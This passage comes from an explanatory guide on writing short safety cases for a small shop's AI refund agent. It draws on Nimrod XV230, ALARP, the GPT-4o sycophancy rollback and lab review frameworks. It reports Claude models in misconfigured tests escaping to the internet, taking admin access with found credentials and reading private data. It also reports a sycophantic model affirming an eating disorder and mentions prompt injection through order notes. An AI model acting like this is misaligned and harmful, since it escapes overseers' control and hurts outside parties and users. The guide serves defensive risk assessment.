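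According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, a safety case typically has to show that people have identified all the risks, put suitable controls in place and arranged to monitor them. Showing that they have identified all the risks is the hardest part, because analysts can overlook most threats without realising it, as the newspaper teams did.

Safety cases spread through British industry after 1988, when an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, described a safety case as the way an operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe. That description suits a small team, which usually has no regulator to convince.

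### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor. Within a minute the aircraft lost pressure. The crew turned towards Kandahar and sent a Mayday, but their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, the pilot of a Harrier flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

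The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment containing a very hot air pipe. The danger had built up over two decades. The manufacturer fitted the pipe in about 1969, its successor company added a cooling system to the pipe in about 1979, and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling followed in about 1989.

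If that explanation is right, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it both worked as designed. An analyst who looked only for faulty parts would have missed the danger. Similarly, a team that looks only for bugs in the refund agent would miss the address leak, in which every tool works as intended.

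### Four years of work and an unfinished hazard

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames all three.

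BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". For many of these, it only vaguely recommended further work. H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately kept quiet about how much it had left unfinished. The MOD's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off the work, without reading any of the reports. According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

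Army Technology reported that the leader of the MOD's team told the inquest they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable". He said it should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action.

The safety case also contained false statements about the compartment and its surroundings. The Military Aviation Authority lists them, and the four below would have been easy to check.

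| According to the safety case | In reality | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the compartment | The compartment had neither | Look inside |
| Crews used the hot pipe only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight | Ask a crew |
| Insulation kept the outside of the pipe cooler | It had gaps, was in poor condition in places and didn't cover the whole pipe | Inspect the pipe |
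| A fuel coupling leaked once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 | Read the maintenance records |

If the leak rate applied to a whole aircraft, it would take about 3,400 Nimrods flying around the clock to produce 30 leaks a year. The rate may have applied to each coupling separately, which would narrow the gap, but experience in service still showed that it was far too low.

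The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. An afternoon at the base could have exposed all four errors.

Haddon-Cave knew which compartment had burned when he judged this work, so hindsight may have made H73 look more obvious than it was. That doesn't excuse the false statements, because nobody had to foresee the accident to notice that a fire extinguisher was missing. His conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss is less certain. Someone would also have had to pay for a fix or restrict refuelling, at a time when the MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20%. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

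### Thirty years of flying

Haddon-Cave found that a widespread assumption lay behind these failures: the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed.

The record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft and its use had changed between 1975 and 2005. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 16 years old, other parts had aged, and the RAF had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s. The record also contained warnings. Fuel leaks had become so common that people stopped worrying about them, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was still unfinished, so the team writing it could have used the rupture as evidence.

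The shop could make this mistake after its refund agent has run for six months without incident. If it changed the reply templates in the fifth month, it has one month of experience with the current agent, and even that is weak evidence of how the agent would handle attacks nobody has tried.

### Why length is a poor measure of scrutiny

The Nimrod safety case produced what Haddon-Cave called "a large amount of paper", but no one properly assessed the most important hazard. He found the same pattern in other military safety cases. Some were long partly to justify the consultants' invoices or to give the report a "thud factor". Diagrams of the argument could be several yards long. Trivial hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones, which made it hard to find the dangers that could destroy an aircraft.

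A manager reviewing the Nimrod safety case could usefully have asked which hazards were still open, how bad each could be, and who outside the author's team had checked the claims about the worst ones. BAE Systems could have answered the first question with a list that included H73. Asking how many hours or pages had gone into the safety case would have been less useful, and the answer would have sounded reassuring.

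A reader can test every claim on one page but can't realistically do so with several binders, though a team can also write one page without checking anything. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors that they were managing risk rather than assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, proportionate and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

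### As low as reasonably practicable

The British test for how much a team must do about a hazard it has found is that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine.

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, a tunnel miners use to get to work. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that an owner who failed to do this could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not reasonably practicable. Many of the mine's roads needed no extra support, and the road at issue already had timber along half its length, so the cost of making it safe was not great compared with the danger.

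In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith described a calculation with the risk on one side and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it on the other. An owner may leave out a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* still uses the court's definition. As a formula, the owner may omit a precaution only if

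*cost > d × expected harm prevented*

where *d* is well above 1. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, *d* equals 1. The judgment doesn't give a number for gross disproportion.

In the earlier example, the shop has a 10% chance each year of a bad weekend that loses it $20,000, or $2,000 a year on average. The table compares three precautions, each on its own. All the costs are invented.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss in a bad weekend | Expected yearly loss prevented | Cost ÷ benefit | Ordinary test | Gross disproportion test |
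|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of ten refunds a day | $200 | $4,000 | $1,600 | 0.1 | Adopt | Adopt |
| Someone checks refunds on Saturday and Sunday | $2,600 | $8,000 | $1,200 | 2.2 | Omit | Probably adopt |
| Staff approve every reply and refund | $18,000 | $0 | $2,000 | 9 | Omit | Probably omit |

The tests disagree only about the weekend checks. The law behind ALARP protects people's health and safety, so it doesn't oblige a shop to guard its own money this carefully, and the shop can reasonably use the ordinary test there. The stricter test is a better model for harm to customers, because it puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to save money.

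The timing of a precaution affects its cost. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, rules out accepting a less protective option on the grounds that it is significantly cheaper. But under the same guidance, a measure required in a new plant may not be reasonably practicable in an existing one. The shop can add a refund cap cheaply before release, while a later redesign might interrupt its support service.

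The legal basis of the test is less solid than HSE's guidance may suggest. The trade magazine SHP notes that the main safety statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, doesn't define "reasonably practicable" and that no clear case law settles its meaning. HSE has used Edwards, a personal-injury claim, to support a much broader policy.

Analysis also takes time and effort, so a team can use the same reasoning to decide whether to do another day of it. The benefit is the chance of finding a problem multiplied by the harm the fix would prevent. If nobody acts on the findings, the benefit is zero. This is roughly what happened with H73, which the analysts listed and then left open.

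The calculation must also come before the decision. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) lists ALARP arguments "tagged on" at the end among the faults inspectors commonly find. By then the designers have chosen an option, and the author's job is to defend it.

### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who developed STPA and wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her main objection, which is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. An engineer who has to show that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so, and a regulator who reads the result may adopt the engineer's view instead of challenging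 it.

The Nimrod safety case fits this description well. Once its authors had written that a fire suppression system protected the compartment, they had little reason to ask how a fire might start there. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose article Haddon-Cave recommended, noted that safety cases also become one-sided because their authors often start after the designers have finished, when admitting a serious problem would mean an expensive redesign.

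Safety engineers argued about Leveson's point on a mailing list in 2014. In the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why assessors of civil aircraft, who mostly don't work from the same kind of safety case, don't suffer from the bias "in spades". In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a contributor knew of companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached it.

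This reply is reasonable but incomplete. If assessors are equally biased under both systems, safety cases are no worse than the alternative, but the bias is still there. The reply also relies on one experienced person's impression, and people are poor at noticing their own biases. The same contributor made a stronger point, that a bad argument for a system's safety doesn't prove the system is dangerous, because some systems with poor arguments turn out to be safe enough. A critic who finds a flaw in the shop's safety case has reason to investigate, but hasn't yet shown that the agent will cause harm.

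Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some critics and reject the idea that people write them only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) goes further and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. If so, telling authors to be objective won't help much, and a team needs someone else to attack the argument.

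### Do they make systems safer?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues (2016) describe them as accepted practice in several high-risk industries, but cite studies that found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness as a regulatory tool. Habli and colleagues point out that researchers also haven't established whether most other safety activities work or justify their cost. As late as 2018, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* noted that little was known about what safety experts thought of the method's benefits and problems.

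If accidents fall after an industry adopts safety cases, it's hard to tell whether the safety cases were the cause, because companies usually change their equipment, training and inspections in the same years. Nimrod shows that a safety case can give false reassurance, and critics often cite it. For example, a paper on oil and gas safety hosted by the MIT Energy Initiative uses Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture". But a single failure can't show how often safety cases give false reassurance, or how many accidents other safety cases prevented.

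Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case's conclusion. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. The techniques' inventors usually demonstrate them on one example where the answer looks plausible, which is also how AURA's inventors presented their risk score. If the shop's team wrote that it was "95% confident" in its safety case, the number would add nothing to the evidence.

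For a large organisation, this is an uncomfortable basis for spending four years and £400,000. A small team can accept weaker evidence because it can write a page in an hour and learn from the first test whether the page was worth writing.

### Reusable safety cases for AI

Engineers traditionally write a new safety case for each project. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that this won't work for AI, because models change too quickly, the evidence comes in many forms, and the people doing the work often have no experience of safety cases. The paper proposes reusable templates instead. Each template contains a pattern for the claim, a structure for arguing that claim, and the kinds of evidence that could support the argument. A team can adapt one template to its own system or join several into a complete case.

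This would save a three-person team a lot of time and might keep it from forgetting a whole part of the argument. But a template encourages people to fill in the boxes. Kelly describes this trap as the routine safety case, whose author squeezes a new system into a structure that somebody accepted before. He suggests that organisations should worry when all the safety cases in a field begin to look alike. An AI template could make this worse, because a language model can complete one in seconds with plausible text that nobody has checked.

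A sensible compromise is to reuse the questions but answer them again for each agent. "How could money leave?" is a good question for any agent with a payment tool, but the answer has to come from a test with this agent's own key. Before testing, the team should also write down what result would prove each claim wrong, such as "an eleventh refund goes through", so that they know exactly what to try. Nobody has shown that this reduces confirmation bias in safety cases, but it takes only a few minutes. The Nimrod team would have had to write "there is no such system in the compartment" next to their claim about fire suppression.

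### A one-page safety case for the refund agent

The example below assumes the shop has added these safeguards from earlier sections: a cap of ten refunds a day, replies made from fixed templates and sent only to the email address on the order, and a read-only database login. The test results are invented.

The claim is that the refund agent is safe enough to answer the shop's support email and refund up to $100 an order without staff approval. "Safe enough" means wrong refunds cost at most $4,000 over a weekend, no stranger receives a customer's private details, and the agent can't do other serious harm.

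For this argument, we assume that the agent obeys every hostile email. Three sub-claims cover the money it could pay out, the information it could send and anything else its credentials allow. If all three are true, the claim holds however badly the model behaves.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds can't exceed $4,000 between Friday evening and Monday morning | Using the agent's key, a developer tried a $101 refund, a second $60 refund on the same order, and an eleventh refund in one day. The payment system rejected all three. | Any of these refunds goes through, or staff can't stop the agent on Monday morning |
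| No stranger can get a customer's private details from the agent | A developer wrote from an unknown address about a test order, and the reply went to the address on the order. The templates have no field for a home address. The screen where staff read the agent's notes loaded nothing from the web. | An unknown address receives order details, or opening a note sends a request to an outside website |
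| The agent can't do other serious harm | A search of the server found four credentials. The database rejected an attempt to change a test order. No other account uses the support mailbox for password resets. The AI company's key has a spending cap. | Someone finds a fifth credential that allows harm, or a harmful use of one of the four |

The safety case covers the agent's present purpose, tools, credentials, templates and data sources. If any of these changes, someone must recheck the affected sub-claims before the agent resumes work.

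A thief who has taken over a customer's mailbox could still read replies meant for that customer. The shop's owner has accepted this risk because the replies contain only an order number and a delivery date.

The limit is $4,000 because the cap resets at midnight and the period from Friday evening to Monday morning spans four calendar days, which allows 40 refunds of $100. A team that counted only Saturday and Sunday would have written $2,000, and a reviewer could have caught the error by counting the days.

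None of the evidence depends on the model resisting an attack, so the page remains valid if the model changes. A safety case that relied on the model ignoring hostile emails would need far more testing and would become invalid each time the model was updated.

The sub-claim about other harm is the weakest. A developer can test a refund cap directly, but a search that finds four credentials doesn't rule out a fifth. The Nimrod safety case failed on the same kind of claim, because it overlooked the path from the fuel valve to the hot pipe. A reviewer with only an hour should spend most of it on this sub-claim.

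That reviewer should be someone who didn't write the page, and the team should also show it to whoever answers difficult complaints. These staff are the shop's equivalent of the crews at Kinloss. They may know, for instance, that a colleague raises the refund cap to 50 every December to get through the Christmas returns. The developer who ran the tests in October would have seen the payment system reject the eleventh refund and had no reason to ask whether the cap ever changes.

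## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: how AI labs shorten their own reviews

The shop's one-page safety case holds even if the model obeys every hostile email. A team that instead counts on the model behaving well is relying on tests run by the lab that developed it. Labs also have to decide how much to check each release, and they give many releases a shorter review than others. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after its routine review. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering people.

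This was a chatbot update and involved no payment key or order database. It matters here because OpenAI explained in unusual detail which checks it had run and why they missed a serious fault. The company published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), three days later. Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

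### What OpenAI changed

GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one model. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

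OpenAI intended the April update to make better use of users' feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### The checks it passed

| Check | What it covered | Result |
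|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

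None of these checks measured sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were working on related problems, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

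OpenAI released the update because the metrics were good, even though a few people were uneasy about it. It later called this "the wrong call".

### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

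According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Rolling back the update couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

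### Why the good results meant so little

The A/B test was much less independent of the update's training than it appeared. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the test counted them too. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are any good. This weakens what looks like the strongest evidence in the update's favour, that real users tried the model and liked it.

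An A/B test can also miss harm that is serious but rare. Suppose the flattery would badly harm one user in 10,000, which is 50,000 people among 500 million users. A test with 5,000 users would have a 61% chance of including none of them, and even if it included one, that case would barely change the average.

A longer review of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because more users would have produced more thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI needed a different test, and a small one might have been enough. Staff could have written a few dozen messages where a good answer has to disagree with the user, then compared the old and new models' replies.

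That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and a lab that cancelled every launch on a vague feeling might release very little. But OpenAI described its choice as launching the update or withholding it, when it could also have postponed the launch for a few days and asked the testers what felt off. Their unease was a good reason to do that, even though it was poor evidence for cancelling the update.

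OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even without exact measurements, and to give more weight to expert testers when they disagree with the metrics. It would also add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI had said little about the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce small updates too.

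The refund agent could have the same fault. An overly agreeable model might accept that a customer deserves a refund for a lamp she broke herself. The shop could keep 20 old emails where the right answer was no, and test every new model on them before switching. If the old model wrongly says yes 5% of the time and the new one 30%, the expected number of wrong answers rises from one to six. A small test can catch a broad change like that much more easily than a rare successful attack. The shop should also rent a fixed, dated version of the model if its supplier offers one, so that it can test updates before they reach customers.

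### Which releases get a full assessment

In 2025, OpenAI reserved two heavier checks for certain launches. It tested for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, when a model might be at the frontier, meaning among the most capable in existence. It also had people inside and outside the company attack the system when the launch was a frontier model or a risky new product, and the April update was apparently neither.

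Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out when each lab must look for catastrophic risks. The labs often revise these published frameworks, so the table below gives the version of each.

| Lab | What calls for a fuller assessment | What can get a lighter one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3, February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months; a published explanation if a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report | A model within the range that the last report covered |
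| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | A new frontier model; an agent that substantially advances what AI can do; a change in deployment that makes the old findings inapplicable | Incremental updates and smaller models derived from larger ones, unless their abilities rise unexpectedly |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | The first public release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance | Other later versions |

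Words such as "significantly" and "material" leave a lot to the lab's judgement. Two of the labs used numbers in earlier versions of their policies. Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of such improvements. An outsider with the right data could have checked whether a release met those thresholds more easily than whether it was "significantly more capable".

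*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a related objection to Anthropic's third version from the critic Nathan Calvin, who says it abandons commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

The lighter track assumes that if a lab has tested a strong model and found its risks acceptable, a weaker model should be acceptable too, because it can do less damage. This is a sensible way to save work on catastrophic risks, where the main concern is what a model can do, but it works badly for flattery or prompt injection, which depend on how the model tends to behave. In Anthropic's tests with a trained attacker, attacks succeeded about thirty times as often against Claude Fable 5.1 as against the smaller Sonnet 5. Under all three frameworks, a full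 assessment depends mainly on whether a model has become more capable, so the GPT-4o update could have passed through any of them without one.

Outside evaluators also do lighter checks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests. This level of review may well be proportionate for an incremental release, but METR was assessing how well the model could do AI research, which has little to do with handling refunds.

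### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

Less than two weeks before the flattery incident, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card, the document in which a lab describes a model's safety tests. The release included two smaller, cheaper models, mini and nano, the kind a shop might well choose for answering email. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it wouldn't get a separate card.

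Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are voluntary but are the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a report more important. In May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that GPT-4.1 added no new ways to interact with the model and was less intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed.

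Heidecke's argument is a good one for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether GPT-4.1 sticks to its task. A week after the release, the security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 wandered off topic and permitted deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it had an interest in finding problems, but developers had no system card to compare SplxAI's results with.

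### What a lab's assessment can't cover

Even a long system card describes a model only in the lab's test settings. The shop's agent adds to that model a mailbox, an order database, a payment key, reply templates and instructions, none of which the lab has seen.

| Question | Can the lab's assessment answer it? |
|---|---|
| Could the model help someone make a biological weapon? | Yes, and the shop couldn't test this itself |
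| Does the model resist injected instructions? | Partly, for the lab's own scenarios |
| Does it give in to insistent customers? | Only if the lab tested something similar |
| Can the payment key refund more than $100? | No |
| Do the order records contain text written by strangers? | No |

The last question is easy to overlook. If customers can type a delivery note when they order, a stranger can put a hostile instruction in the order database, and the agent will read it when looking up an order. No test by the lab could reveal this weakness, because it is in the shop's order form.

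The lab's assessment can still help the shop choose a model, since models differ in how easily attackers can mislead them and how often they cheat on a task. But it can't replace a review of the shop's own tools and data.

Companies that sell agents have published little that a small team could use instead. The latest AI Agent Index (Staufer and colleagues, February 2026, revised in May) covers agents as of 2025. Its website lists the four agents with their own published safety evaluations: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. The index found no such evaluation for agents built on another company's model, as the shop's is.

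| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Any internal safety results disclosed | 5 |
| Any information about outside testing | 7 |

These figures cover only what companies disclose, so some of the other 23 may have had outside tests that nobody announced, but customers can't tell which. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. It also found that nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a fault in one of these models could affect many products.

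Leon Staufer, who led the work, told Free Malaysia Today (2026) that behaviours critical to safety "emerge from the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself". A test of the model alone would miss the attack in IMDA's example, where an attacker plants instructions in an agent's long-term memory.

### Low risk because the model can't do much yet

A lab's conclusion can also go out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July and dealt with three catastrophic risks: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

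*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion on the first of these. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

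Jurkovic and colleagues also did a light review. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or block it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Limited capability is a good reason to call a model safe only while the limit lasts. In observations recorded on 23 September, ten weeks after the date the report covered, METR (2026) called the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks whose results can be checked. In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had access to much more of Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated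 research.

Anthropic needs to check that the reason it used in July still applies before reusing it for a September model. None of this means that Mythos 5.2 is dangerous, and METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

A small team can rely on a model's limited capability without noticing. The shop's developer might leave an old hosting password on the agent's server, thinking the model would never work out how to use it. That may be true of this year's model. Deleting the password would be better, but writing "Claude Haiku 5.5 couldn't do this" instead of "the agent couldn't do this" would at least show whoever upgrades the model next year that the claim needs rechecking.

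### Sealed test environments that had internet access

Labs with far more staff than the shop also miss basic checks. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments, which an outside partner built, to the open internet.

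The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so the network was one of the main protections for outsiders. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and that an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems.

The fourth case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, gives the sequence:

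1. The model accidentally cut off the machine it was supposed to attack, which made the task impossible.
2. It recognised this and tried to abort, but a second misconfiguration, in Anthropic's own test software, kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times.
3. It explored its surroundings, found a way out to the internet, and reached a machine that belonged to an outside party. It stated that it believed the machine was part of the exercise.
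4. It found a password in a file, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information.

The session ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed this one. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which staff believed that Claude could have reached the internet, and used an AI agent to search them. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer, which had not yet read anything. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for a closer look. The scan found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

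The misconfigurations explain how the models got out but not everything they did next. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed "a failure of operational security", but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A separate incident supports placing some of the blame on the models. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

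Like the students who wrote that encryption keys were stored safely, Anthropic seems to have assumed the environment was sealed rather than testing it. Trying to open an outside website from inside might have exposed the connection within a minute. That test might also have missed it, since in at least the January case the model had to explore before it found the way out. A thorough check would have meant listing every route out and trying each one.

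The shop would have the same problem if a test copy of its refund agent could reach real customers. Before the first test, a developer can replace every customer's address in the copied orders with one of her own and swap the live payment key for a test key. She can then check the stop command by starting a batch of test replies and telling the agent to stop halfway through. In January, the stop command at Anthropic failed even though the model was trying to use it.

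## A refund agent built by three people: a worked review

Suppose an owner, a developer and a support worker run the online shop. They have a sketch of the refund agent and want to release it. All the figures about the shop are assumptions. The shop receives 200 support emails a day and makes three or four refunds a day, each for up to $100. The three value an hour of anyone's time at $100.

| Step | Person-hours | Result |
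|---|---|---|
| List privileges | 3 | Every credential, and every way money or data can leave |
| Calculate worst-case exposure | 1 | The largest loss in dollars, and the number of customers affected |
| Remove what the agent doesn't need | 6 | A smaller worst case |
| Screen | 1 | A decision on whether to look further, and where |
| Look for remaining flaws | 4 | Two separate lists of threats, compared |
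| Test | 8 | Results for the limits, the stop command and 300 old emails |
| Write the one-page safety case | 2 | Claims that someone else has tried to refute |
| Release in stages | 10 | Evidence from real use |
| **Total** | **35** | |

Staff now spend about three minutes on each email, or ten hours a day in total, so the review takes as much time as three and a half days of the work the agent would take over. For a shop that gets ten emails a day, the review would take as much time as 70 days of that work, so the owner should probably keep answering the emails herself.

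### Cutting privileges before looking for flaws

The developer spends an hour listing credentials and finds four. The owner lists the ways money or data could leave the shop, and the support worker explains how staff handle refunds in practice, including the unwritten exceptions.

The team then calculates the worst case. There are 500 orders recent enough to refund, and the agent could refund $100 on each over a weekend, which would cost $50,000. The earlier figure of $20,000 was based on 200 wrong refunds, but nothing in the sketch limits the agent to 200. The mailbox also holds emails from 1,000 customers, and many of these emails include a home address.

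The next six hours probably do more for safety than any others. The developer makes five changes:

- The payment system stops the agent's refunds at $500 a day, so the most the shop can lose over a weekend is $2,000, counting Friday and Monday.
- A new database login is read-only and hides names and home addresses.
- Replies use fixed templates and go only to the email address on the order.
- Accounts that used the support mailbox for password resets move to another address.
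- The AI company's key gets a spending cap.

Some emails may not need an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends considering whether to simplify or drop a repetitive process before automating it. If half the shop's emails are from customers asking where a parcel is, a tracking link in the dispatch email could prevent most of them.

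### An hour of screening

The agent still needs supervision under Meta's Rule of Two, so the team has to look further, and Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* can help it decide where. Its seven yes-or-no questions cover the agent's credentials, records of its actions, human control, the model's built-in safeguards, limits on its tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and tests for prompt injection. After the cuts, the shop can answer yes to most of them, but it doesn't screen incoming email yet and hasn't tested for prompt injection.

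A "yes" shows only that a safeguard exists. A shop whose staff approve every action without reading it could honestly answer "yes" to the question about human control. The questions also don't cover the size of the possible loss, so the team should treat each "no" as a task rather than add up the answers as a score.

### When to stop looking for flaws

The team can estimate whether another review is worth its cost:

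*value of a review = chance of a hidden flaw × share of such flaws the review finds × loss the flaw would cause*

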